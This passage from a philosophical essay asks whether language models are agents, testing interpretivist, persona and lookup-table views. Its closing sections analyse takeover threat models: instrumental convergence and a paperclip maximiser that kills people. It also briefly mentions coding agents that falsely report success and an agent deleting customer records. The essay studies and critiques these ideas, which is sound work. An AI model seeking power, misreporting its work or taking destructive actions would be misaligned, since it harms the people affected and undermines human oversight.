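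Beckmann and Butlin use this example to argue against threads. Some services switch models during a conversation. The new model can't use the numbers the old one stored, so it has to process the transcript again and compute its own. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that switching models creates a new mind, though it starts with the same transcript. When the same model continues on another server, it recreates almost exactly the same internal states, so the same mind may continue.

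This argument depends on what happens inside the models, so it should persuade representationalists more than interpretivists. An interpretivist would ask whether the old attributions still predict what happens after the switch. The desire to complete the rhyme still does, though the desire to end the line with "rabbit" does not. Similarly, if a new model took over Monday's chess game, the desire to win might predict its moves just as well, even if the new model dropped the old one's plan to attack on the left.

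### The character that the model plays

A user can change what a model seems to want mid-conversation by asking it to play a pirate. On Shanahan's role-play view, this is because beliefs and desires belong at most to the characters a model plays. On his view, the model itself can produce a vast range of characters and has no desires of its own. It also doesn't have to settle on one character. The opening moves of a chess game are compatible with both a patient teacher and a boastful rival, and Shanahan describes the model as role-playing a distribution of characters at once. The desire to win on Monday would belong to whichever chess opponent emerged, and would last only as long as the model played that opponent.

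Keeling and Street argue that some characters' desires are real, because characters can be real patterns in Dennett's sense. They start with a character whose desires aren't real. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, she as the Ruthless Queen and he as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her desire to keep order at court. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen. Roberta's desires and beliefs also explain what happens when she steps out of the role to argue about the rules. Attributing minds only to the two players therefore explains the game better than attributing minds to the players and their characters, so the Queen has no mind of her own.

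Keeling and Street think language models are different because there is no Roberta behind the character. They also deny that the user imagines the character's mind, the way the castaway Chuck imagines a mind for Wilson, a volleyball, in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, since Wilson never does anything that could prove either wrong. But if two people disagree about whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request, they can make the request and find out.

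The comparison with Wilson shows that the behaviour has a pattern, but not that the pattern belongs to the character. Two suggestions imply that there is a player behind the character after all. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model always wants to please the user, and Frankish suggests that a chatbot wants only to play the chat game, much as Roberta wants to keep her game going.

Keeling and Street give two reasons for denying that there is such a player. One is that many copies of a model, or even different models, may contribute to a conversation. But they also say a character can survive a change of model because the pattern is in the conversation, and a player's desire to please could survive in the same way. Their better reason is that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, chat models behave much like base models and produce text that beliefs and desires don't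 help explain. This is some evidence against a player who is always present, but weaker evidence against a desire to please, since that desire would predict little when there is no user to please.

Researchers have also looked for characters inside models. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues asked three models to answer questions as each of 275 characters, such as a librarian, a ghost and a bohemian, and averaged the model's internal activity for each character. Most of the differences between characters lay along a few dimensions. In Google's Gemma 2, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation, although the model's activity has thousands. In all three models, the most important dimension ran from characters like the usual helpful assistant to strange ones such as ghosts and demons.

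In another study, Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that indicated how much a model liked a task. When the model acted as the usual assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it acted as an "evil" character, the pattern was strong for phishing. This suggests that at least some preferences depend on the character, and that the model underneath doesn't have a separate set.

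Beckmann and Butlin distinguish these deeper characters, which they call personas, from superficial roles. An assistant playing Voldemort will still refuse harmful requests, but a model that training or a long conversation has pushed much further into the part will not refuse them. The superficial case is like that of Roberta and the Queen, with the assistant as Roberta, so an observer predicting whether "Voldemort" will help with a crime should ask what the assistant wants.

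A persona can also change during a conversation. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, a user kept asking a model about its own experience until it began to describe itself as conscious. When the researchers limited how far its internal activity could move from the assistant's, it no longer described itself that way. Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on a similar conversation. Without changing the text, they moved the numbers the model had stored for its own earlier replies about 15% towards the assistant. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original numbers, and a language model every time with the altered ones. The character had lasted partly because the model drew on stored traces of how it had behaved before.

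If the desires belong to a persona, we can count personas in two ways. We could say that a new individual begins whenever the persona changes, even in the middle of a conversation, or that a persona is the same individual in every conversation where it appears. For example, suppose a user becomes attached to a persona called Aura, loses their account, and then coaxes the same model into being Aura again. They would naturally say that they had got Aura back. But the new Aura would remember nothing, and two users could be talking to Auras with contradictory beliefs at the same time. The number of distinct personas is also uncertain, since the evidence comes mostly from small models and from characters that researchers asked for.

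### Better predictions, shorter-lived goals

The candidates give very different answers about how long the desires in the chess and poetry example last.

| What has the desires | What it wants | How long the desire lasts | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trained weights | Something common to both days, such as pleasing the user | As long as anyone runs the model | Predicts few particular moves or lines |
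| A copy on one piece of hardware | Whatever its current users ask for | Until the work moves to another machine | One chip may serve both users, and one game may use many chips |
| The conversation | To win on Monday, to write a good poem on Tuesday | Until the conversation ends | Predicts badly if the character changes partway |
| The character in one conversation | To win as a boastful rival, perhaps to lose gracefully as a patient teacher | Until the character changes or the conversation ends | Many short-lived agents |
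| A persona across conversations | To be helpful, as the assistant on both days | As long as the model can still take on the persona | No memory connects its appearances |

An observer can usually predict more of the behaviour by attributing desires to the conversation rather than the weights, and more still by attributing them to a character within the conversation, but at each step the desires don't last as long. Chalmers likewise describes personas as "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified". The shorter duration matters for arguments about AI takeover, which depend on goals that persist.

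How well the attributions fit doesn't determine how finely an observer should divide a system into agents. Congdon suggests treating each token as the product of the preceding text and the weights used for that token. If each token had its own agent, which wanted only to write that token, the attributions would fit perfectly but predict nothing. Positing such agents is the same mistake as choosing a goal after seeing what a system has done.

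Dennett's compression test gives a reason to stop earlier. Suppose an observer has a record of 20 conversations containing 1,000 sentences, and needs 100 bits to state one set of desires. Whatever the desires fail to predict, the observer has to list separately. With invented but plausible numbers, the total length of the description might be:

- One set of desires for everything: 100 bits, plus 5,000 for the exceptions, or 5,100.
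- One set for each conversation: 2,000 bits, plus 500 for the exceptions, or 2,500.
- One set for each sentence: 100,000 bits and no exceptions.
- One shared set, with a 20-bit addition for each conversation: 100 + 400 + 500, or 1,000.

The last description is the shortest because it doesn't repeat what the conversations have in common. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman propose something similar, in which each conversation has an agent that wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. Beckmann and Butlin object that this wouldn't predict a persona like Aura, which can emerge without anyone asking for it. The observer could allow for this by also recording which persona is active, and that takes few bits if there are few personas.

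A description of this kind fits well and includes desires present in every conversation, but it doesn't show whether there is one lasting agent or 20 short-lived ones with similar desires. Two strangers who each want to be rich don't share a goal, so neither has any reason to help the other. Researchers could test which is true of a language model by checking whether it will do worse in one conversation so that another goes better. An agent that only wants to be helpful in Monday's conversation has no reason to do worse in it for the sake of Tuesday's.

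Even a short-lived agent could have desires about the distant future, just as people who make wills want things to happen after they die. Monday's chess player could want the user to become a strong player by spring, although it would have only one conversation to bring this about.

### Memory, long tasks and cooperating copies

The end of a conversation is no longer a clear boundary when an agent keeps notes between sessions. Suppose the chess player in Monday's session writes in a file that the user wants to improve at endgames, and on Thursday the model reads the file and suggests an endgame exercise. An observer can predict Thursday's behaviour from a desire that began on Monday, which gives an interpretivist good reason to treat the two sessions as the work of one agent.

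Birch's doctors are a much better comparison here than they were for a single conversation, since Thursday's session receives only notes. Chalmers's definition of a successor requires the whole conversation to pass from one copy to the next, so it would have to allow for degrees to cover this case. If the user deletes the line about endgames from the file, the desire probably disappears, and if somebody else changes "endgames" to "openings", the agent will probably pursue openings instead.

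An agent that works on one long task in a single thread may keep the same goal throughout without needing notes between sessions, however finely we divide the rest of its behaviour. But a longer task also gives its character more time to drift. Keeling and Street think a character can survive gradual drift, as a person survives growing up, but may be replaced by a new one after a sudden change, such as one caused by a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training.

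When several copies work together, dividing the system more finely can make predictions worse. Suppose one copy proposes chess moves, a second looks for flaws in them and a third makes the final choice. The second copy spends the game arguing against moves, so someone who watched only that copy might think it wanted to lose. A desire to win explains what the three copies do together. An interpretivist should therefore be willing to treat the team as the agent, just as people say that a company wants to enter a new market.

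This doesn't mean all copies of a model form one agent. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to be unusually good at coordinating across copies. One reader replied in a comment that this is true mainly of teams people have designed, such as coding agents working on the same task. Monday's chess player and a copy writing a poem for somebody else have no shared task and no way to communicate.

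Douglas and colleagues also found that telling an AI system to identify with its persona or with its whole family of models, for instance, can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A chess-playing AI that identified with Monday's conversation might have no reason to care what happened on Tuesday, while one that identified with every copy of the model might have one.

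## Whether being predictable in this way is enough for agency

Suppose an observer treats something, such as Monday's conversation about chess, as the agent and can predict it very well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Under the interpretivist criterion, it is then an agent. But a machine could perhaps be just as predictable without any internal process that anyone would call thinking.

### Block's machine and Peacocke's puppet

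In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one person always says something sensible. They write that person's replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would, to keep them consistent, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that start with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

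An observer could use Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires to predict what the machine will print, but Block thinks the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knew the man's method would call him a brilliant player because of the brilliant moves in his games.

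Block was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything someone might say. His machine is equally a problem for interpretivism, since its replies fit a set of beliefs and desires as well as a person's do. Interpretivists can't avoid the problem by pointing out that the machine can only type, because a robot could work the same way. An intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of such pictures fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle choose a response to each one and store the list in a robot.

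Christopher Peacocke's version involves a body that looks human but has no brain. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, using a stored list of what a typical person would do after every possible history of stimulation. The neighbours could predict the body as well as they predict each other, but Peacocke says it has no beliefs or desires.

The radio link in Peacocke's case is not much of a problem for interpretivists. A coding agent already works by remote control, because a program on someone's laptop carries out commands from a neural network in a data centre. The laptop and the network together may want the tests to pass, even though the laptop alone doesn't. If the computer on Mars worked out what to do as it went along, an interpretivist could treat it and the body as one agent. The case is difficult only because the computer looks up its answers, as Block's machine does.

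### Could anyone build one?

Block considers the objection that his machine is too big to exist. Suppose there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. Then there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 particles.

Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, grants that such machines may be logically possible but thinks this is unimportant. He compares believers with magnets. People identified magnets by their ability to attract iron before physicists discovered how the atoms inside them line up. Someone could ask whether a thing that attracted iron without this structure would be a magnet, but a physicist who found one would have more important questions than what to call it. Similarly, Dennett thinks that in the actual world only an intelligent agent will ever pass the Turing test, in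 which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He accepts that internal structure matters to the extent that something inside a believer has to change when its beliefs change, so a head full of sawdust couldn't have beliefs.

Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short versions of the Turing test. This is weak evidence that they are agents, since even ELIZA fooled people in short conversations. Dennett's claim is plausible only for long, searching tests.

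Block answers that a definition has to cover every logically possible case, so a counterexample refutes it even if nobody could build the machine. He also doubts that the machine is as impractical as the calculation suggests. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could also have the machine ramble, since most people would get bored and ramble in a long test, and rambling is easier to imitate. But he admits that such shortcuts only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

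Block and Dennett are both right, because they are defending different claims. Block refutes interpretivism as a definition that holds for every imaginable case. Dennett doesn't offer such a definition, and Block's machine is no objection to his view as an account of the believers that can actually exist. That account is enough for questions about language models, provided that they are not lookup tables themselves.

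A language model can't store a separate answer to every possible prompt. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, but a model with a trillion weights has only 10^12 numbers in which to store answers. Millière and Buckner add that models do memorise some of their training text word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they also write things that appear nowhere in that text. Even so, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that models are mimics like Block's machine, and concludes that rejecting it still depends on careful study of how models learn and what happens inside them.

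A model could fall between Block's machine and a person, for instance by storing many examples and blending those closest to the new case. But it would go wrong in cases unlike any of its examples, and predictions based on its beliefs and desires would fail there too. Interpretivists can therefore use their criterion to identify this kind of mimic, but not Block's machine.

Dennett also denies that looking things up is a sign of mindlessness. A navigator can find a ship's position from printed tables because someone did the hard mathematics in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night preparing witty replies for the next day, they would still have been his replies. This is weak support for counting the machine as an agent, since its programmers wrote its replies. Dennett himself says that someone who inspected such a machine might be unsure who the intelligent agent was. A coding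 agent also depends on what people wrote earlier, but nobody wrote down what it should do on finding that this application's settings file is missing from this folder.

### Adding a condition on inner workings

An interpretivist who wants to deny agency even to a hypothetical version of Block's machine can add a condition on how a system produces its behaviour. Block discusses a condition, drawing on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. He objects that a clever version of his machine might keep the growth manageable for long enough to pass, while people might fail if the condition allowed no such growth. An interpretivist who adds the condition also concedes that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a system is an agent.

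An interpretivist could easily avoid the problem with exponential growth by requiring only that the system doesn't look up a ready-made response to each situation. This admits that the inner process matters, but it changes interpretivism little. Block rules out one kind of inner process without prescribing another, since he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. An interpretivist who does the same is still not a representationalist, because the condition does not require a separate item in the head for each belief.

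Interpretivism would have a bigger problem if every new counterexample called for a new condition. In another of Block's counterexamples, a computer calculates how every particle in your body would move and makes a robot move accordingly. Block thinks the computer is not doing philosophy, even when the robot defends your philosophical opinions, because it only calculates trajectories. This example is much less convincing, because the calculation contains something corresponding to every part of your brain and changes as your brain would. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life also consists only of cells following a rule, and it still plays chess. An interpretivist can reasonably accept that the robot and its computer have beliefs.

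*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that no inner condition is necessary, because the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows that it lacks intelligence. That would suit an interpretivist who wants to look only at behaviour. But Block stipulates that the machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, so it is hard to see what in the conversation would reveal that it lacks intelligence.

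### Beliefs and desires as shorthand

Real language models raise a different doubt. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that the mail server refuses to talk to the network. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) treats such remarks as harmless uses of the intentional stance, because everyone knows that they are shorthand and nobody tries to correct a watch by talking to it. People are more likely to forget that these remarks are shorthand when they talk about language models.

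Shanahan thinks it is more accurate to say that someone who asks a model for the country south of Rwanda is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing anything about a star. Containing the fact about Burundi is not enough for believing it either, since an encyclopedia contains it and has no beliefs.

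This argument is about the bare model. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system built around a model has beliefs. He says a simple question-answering system does not, because it has nothing outside its own words to check them against. But a coding agent can check its claim that the tests now pass by running them, and if they fail, it changes what it says and does next. By Shanahan's standard, the coding agent has a much better claim to beliefs than the chatbots of 2022, and he never ruled out that a future system might qualify.

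For Shanahan, to ask whether a system "really" believes something is also to ask whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the system. People who learn how a watch works can easily stop saying that it realises things, because they can predict it better from its mechanism. So it matters whether the design stance gives better predictions for language models too.

We can sometimes predict a language model's mistakes better from how it processes text and what it was trained on than from beliefs and desires. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which is surprising in a system that seems to know how to spell. But someone could predict this mistake if they knew that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of separate letters. Models have also made mistakes with an old riddle in which a boy's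 father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but models still gave this answer when researchers changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash. An observer who knew how often the original riddle appears online would have predicted this better than one who asked what a careful reader would believe.

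In other cases, describing the model as a text predictor gives no prediction until someone works out which text is likely. For "Twinkle, twinkle", one only has to remember the rhyme, but nobody remembers how the record of a coding session continues after an error about a missing file. The obvious way to work it out is to ask what a competent programmer would do next if they wanted the tests to pass and believed that the file was missing. The observer then uses the intentional stance to apply the design stance. Someone who holds the role-play view could say that the belief and desire belong to a character, but the prediction still depends on them.

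### Replies to the debunkers

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two general ways of arguing that language models have no mental states, one of which starts from the models' failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorised answers. Similarly, when a model solves a problem but fails on a slight variation, perhaps it never had the ability the problem was supposed to test.

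Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make mistakes like the one about the surgeon, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although the Ark was Noah's.

This reply defends the claim that a system has a particular ability, but it helps an interpretivist less. Whatever its cause, a failure makes the system harder to predict from its beliefs and desires. An interpretivist can tolerate a few failures of a known kind as exceptions, like the misplaced dots in Dennett's pictures. If failures were common enough and nobody could predict them, it would no longer be worth attributing beliefs and desires to the system.

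The other kind of debunking argument is based on how models are built or trained. According to this argument, a model's apparent beliefs are superfluous because it is only predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues say that such an explanation must compete with the explanation by beliefs, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and must also be the better of the two.

The first condition often fails. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass without showing that the person wasn't thirsty. Training to predict text also includes many tasks that look like reasoning. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", a model has to produce the sum, and it may have learned to add.

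As for the second condition, the debunking explanation is simpler, since it mentions no mental states. But "it predicts the next token" fits whatever the model writes, so it rules nothing out in advance. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to explaining everything people do as matter in motion. By contrast, someone who says that a model understands other people's false beliefs is committed to predicting how it will do on new false-belief problems.

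They accept that some arguments debunking models' reports of consciousness succeed. Models learn from text in which people describe conscious experiences, which alone could explain why a model would describe them too. The same reasoning should make us careful about what models say they want, since people also often write about what they want. An observer should give more weight to what a coding agent does when its first attempt fails than to what it says it wants.

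*Deflating Deflationism* argues that models can have beliefs and desires of a lean kind, without everything that accompanies human ones. Part of the support for this is that people readily attribute mental states to models. Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as evidence that other facts could outweigh. The evidence is weak, because people can react this way even to a simple program like ELIZA. Block recalls that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Grzankowski and colleagues' case against the debunkers doesn't depend on this evidence, but the interpretivist still has to ask how well the attributions predict what models do.

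### Looking inside the network

If researchers could find beliefs and desires directly inside a model, they might not need to interpret its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think that access to a model's internal states makes up for some of the shortage of behavioural evidence. A common tool is a probe, a small program like the one that read the Othello board from a model's internal activity. To look for beliefs, researchers give a model true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and false ones. They record the model's internal activity for each sentence and train the probe to tell from that activity alone whether the sentence is true. If the probe also works on new sentences, the model seems to represent truth, and it may believe what it represents as true.

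Some early probes had learned to detect something other than truth. In a test by Levinstein and Herrmann, described by Millière and Buckner, such probes did worse than chance on negations of the sentences they were trained on. They may have detected something like whether a sentence was a simple positive statement of the sort found on Wikipedia. Later probes have done better.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even a reliable probe could not distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to act as if it were true, whether or not one believes it. For example, a careful builder treats a wall as load-bearing until somebody has checked, without believing that it is. What people accept varies with the stakes, while their beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts. To find out whether a model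 believes a claim or only accepts it, researchers would have to change the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does.

Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. In one experiment, a model writing a couplet was preparing to end the line with one word, but another rhyming word was still influencing what it wrote. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the model wasn't committed to its choice in the way someone with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available. It would help to see what the model does in many situations where its first plan fails, but looking more closely at the same activity wouldn't settle the question.

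Dennett also puts behaviour first, but he treats this as a consequence of what people happened to discover. They found that they could predict human behaviour very well using everyday talk of beliefs and desires, so a theory of what goes on inside people has to account for that success. Scientists could instead have found "belief-boxes" in people's heads that caused their behaviour, and almost identical boxes in redwood trees that did nothing. Explaining the shared inner structure would then have come before explaining the difference in behaviour. But nobody found such boxes, and Dennett adds that systems with quite different insides can behave alike.

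Still, evidence about a system's internal workings can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. It would quickly reveal how Block's machine produces its replies. Millière and Buckner describe a more practical use, for when a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The model may have misread the subject as plural, or read it correctly and chosen the wrong verb form. Researchers can use a probe to see whether the model represents the subject as singular or plural. If the probe indicates plural, they can change only that part of the model's internal activity to singular. If the verb then becomes singular, the model had probably misread the subject.

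To interpret the activity as "plural", researchers first had to know what it normally corresponds to and what it normally makes the model do. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because they agreed with familiar signs of hot and cold, and now trust a thermometer over their own skin. A probe might someday show whether a coding agent that falsely reports success is lying or merely repeating a habit from training. But researchers would first need clear cases of lying to calibrate the probe, and Smith and colleagues had trouble finding any.

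### Dung's five dimensions

Even if language models have beliefs and desires, being predictable by them may be only a small part of agency. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions, so a system can have more agency in some respects than in others.

Goal-directedness is the basic one. In its minimal form, which Dung takes from Dennett, a system is goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control it. The system must seek certain states in many situations and try to maintain them when something disturbs them. A bacterium qualifies because it reliably avoids harmful substances, but a pocket calculator does not, because saying that it wants to calculate correctly doesn't improve our prediction that it will.

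A more demanding form of agency requires the system to choose actions by representing what each would lead to and how valuable those outcomes are. A system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to go well. To tell the difference, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant and see whether the rat still presses the lever. A similar test could tell a coding agent that an application no longer reads its settings file and check whether the agent still edits the file.

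The other four dimensions are:

- Autonomy: the system can start acting by itself. At a higher level, it also learns about the world and acquires goals that its designers didn't give it.
- Efficacy: the system changes the world without needing a person to act for it.
- Planning: the system has learned to do things that are useful only because of what they make possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
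- Acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality: the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or reject them.

According to Dung, a system that lacks minimal goal-directedness has none of the other four. A robot that moved at random would start its own movements and affect its surroundings, but it would have no goals to pursue independently. So a system is an agent, at least minimally, exactly when it has goals in Dennett's sense. Dung thus agrees with interpretivists about what makes a system minimally an agent, and disagrees only with those who think agency involves nothing more.

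Dung's 2024 judgements are about language models without tools. The table's last column applies the same definitions to a 2026 coding agent.

| Dimension | Language models, according to Dung | Language-model agents in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: the goal of predicting text accurately | Clear: finishing the task, by different means if the first ones fail |
| Autonomy | None: they act only when prompted | Minimal: someone sets the task, then the agent takes many steps unprompted |
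| Efficacy | None: they only produce text | Considerable on computers, slight on physical objects |
| Planning | Severely limited if nothing carries over between conversations | High: some can finish tasks that take a person a week |
| Acting for reasons | No score; the examples are humans and perhaps intelligent animals | Disputed |

The entry for autonomy follows Dung, who counts characters in video games as autonomous because they keep acting without further prompts once somebody has started the game. A coding agent also keeps acting once somebody has started it. It scores lower on the more demanding form of autonomy, because its main goal still comes from the user and what it learns during a task usually lasts only as long as its notes.

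Efficacy has changed the most. Dung gives a low score to systems whose effects are confined to a virtual world, but a coding agent that deletes a company's customer records has an effect in the real world. An agent has less efficacy if a person must approve each command, so its score depends partly on how people use it.

Acting for reasons is the hardest to judge. A coding agent can state its reasons, criticise them and change its plan. But Friedman and Duede note that what models say about how they reached an answer is often misleading. Millière and Buckner report that the reasoning a model writes out can be invalid even when its final answer is correct. If an agent's stated reasons don't guide what it does, reflecting on them doesn't count as reflection in Dung's sense.

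A system may also be an agent without having desires of its own. On Patrick Butlin's view, as Millière and Buckner describe it, an agent needs only the ability to learn which of its outputs help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also have an integrated set of goals that it acquired through learning and uses in its practical reasoning. Most language-model agents get their goals from designers or users, so they would be agents without desires in Butlin's sense. An interpretivist would call the goal of passing the tests a desire, wherever it came from. This dispute is partly about the word "desire", but Butlin's stricter notion is more informative about how a system would behave if nobody gave it a task.

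### Which versions of interpretivism survive

Dennett's version of interpretivism still works as an account of minimal agency in systems that can actually exist. On this account, a system is an agent if we can reliably and extensively predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A coding agent is a better example than a chatbot because there is more behaviour to predict. To cover every imaginable machine, an interpretivist has to add that the system doesn't simply look up its responses. With this addition the view is no longer purely behavioural, but it keeps most of its appeal because it still doesn't require finding separate beliefs and desires inside the system.

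Lewis's version probably already excludes Block's machine. Lewis assigns beliefs and desires to a system's physical states by the roles those states normally play, and nothing in the machine plays the role of Aunt Bertha's beliefs. Davidson would exclude it because it has no history of dealing with the things it talks about. But both theories require much more than minimal agency does, since Lewis's principles describe creatures whose values resemble ours and Davidson's requirements exclude dogs.

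List treats predictive success only as evidence of agency. Evidence can mislead, so Block's machine is not a counterexample to his view. However, his view isn't a version of interpretivism, and it still needs a separate account of what agency is.

Minimal agency is a low standard, since a bacterium meets it. Dung's argument about human disempowerment needs an AI that would try to take power, and having goals in the way a bacterium does gives no reason to expect that. Dung suggests that autonomy, efficacy and planning all make dangerous power-seeking more likely, because a system that waits for prompts or needs people to act for it gives them a chance to intervene. Coding agents have also improved most on these dimensions since 2024. Yet a system could score high on all three while working on a task someone had just given it, and have no further goals after finishing it.

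## Whether attributed desires support an inference to persistent goals about the world

Someone who accepts the interpretivist criterion, and who finds Dung's argument for human disempowerment plausible, might combine the two like this:

1. People can predict a language model's behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to it.
2. So the model is an agent and has goals.
3. A capable agent with misaligned goals has reason to seek power.
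4. So a capable language model with misaligned goals will seek power.

For an interpretivist, step 2 follows from step 1. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), for example, counts AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. Step 3 applies instrumental convergence. Dung does not argue this way, but it is easy to do so by accident, because both halves of the argument use the word "goal". In step 2, a goal is any attributed desire, even a desire to end a line of verse with a rhyme, but step 3 is plausible only for some goals. Step 4 also does not follow from step 3, because people often have reasons to do things they never do.

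### How Dung gets from a goal to a takeover

Dung first supports Premise 4 by appealing to instrumental convergence, using the examples of the paperclip maker and people's treatment of gorillas. People wanted space to live in and entertainment for their children, so they reduced the number of gorillas and locked some up, though they had no final desire to do either.

An AI system would not necessarily try to get power just because power would be useful to it, so Dung also assumes that the system is a powerful optimiser, meaning that it does whatever best promotes its final goal. For such a system, the only drawbacks of taking power are losses to that goal. If a system whose final goal is to make paperclips turns a tonne of steel into weapons, it loses the paperclips it could have made from the steel, but the deaths of the people it kills are not a drawback for it.

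Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

Dung's argument needs the last of these, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money and power, but few would commit a serious crime to get them, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

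Dung considers the similar objection that people don't usually try to disempower everyone else, even though power would serve their goals too. Dung replies that nobody is able to, and that anyone who would refuse the chance cares about the rest of humanity. Such people are in a sense aligned, and Premise 4 is only about misaligned systems. But Dung admits that this doesn't fully answer the objection. Human motivation is a messy mixture of drives, and some that hold people back have nothing to do with kindness, such as a dislike of being the centre of attention. An AI system with equally messy motives might also have some quirk that kept it from seeking power.

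Dung has three answers to this:

- Messy motives would make a system's goals hard to predict, but would not make them friendly. Only a small fraction of possible goals involve human wellbeing.
- People seek power to some extent despite their other motives, so an AI system's reasons for seeking power might win out over its other motives.
- AI systems may not have messy motives. In reinforcement learning, the reward function seems to determine a system's final goal, and the system learns to seek other things only as means to it.

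The answer about reinforcement learning conflicts with evidence Dung uses to support Premise 3. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent learned to pursue a means for its own sake, which is one way motives can become messy. Dung does acknowledge considerable uncertainty about how advanced systems will think.

Counting possible goals is a common way to argue for instrumental convergence. Suppose a system can either shut down now or stay on and then settle in state A or state B. It can rank these three outcomes in six ways, and shutdown comes first in only two of them. If it could choose among 99 states after staying on, shutdown would come first in only one ranking in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved more generally in 2021 that when one choice leaves open every option another does and more, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

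Thorstad objects that this theorem is little help in predicting what any particular agent will do. If he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street, he can help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but it isn't luck that he prefers to help. He adds that designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the system would do things like count sheep. By the same theorem, most rearrangements of the system's values would then favour entering this network and never leaving it. If a sensible system would instead treat these states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

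An interpretivist can do better than count the goals that power would serve, because a system's behaviour is evidence of what it wants. Instrumental convergence is supposed to work without such evidence. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, we might predict some of an agent's instrumental goals without knowing anything about its final goals, provided that it is minimally rational. But someone who has evidence about a system's goal should use it. If power wouldn't help achieve the goal that best explains the system's behaviour, it doesn't matter that power would help achieve most other goals.

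### What the goal has to be like

For Dung's reasoning to apply to a system, its goal must meet four requirements:

- **It lasts.** The system must still have the goal by the time it has gained power and can use it.
- **It concerns the world.** Power over people and resources must make a difference to whether the system gets what it wants.
- **It doesn't depend on instructions.** If the system wants something only for as long as somebody asks for it, people can end the pursuit by asking for something else.
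- **It outweighs competing desires.** The system must care about the goal more than about anything it would have to sacrifice or violate to gain power.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, listed among the preconditions of the AI risk argument that some systems pursue goals consistently over long periods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller list in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power. In his account, a system must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough time. If it has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, it might not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. The system must also choose its actions by planning, stick to its plans, and consider taking power as one of its options.

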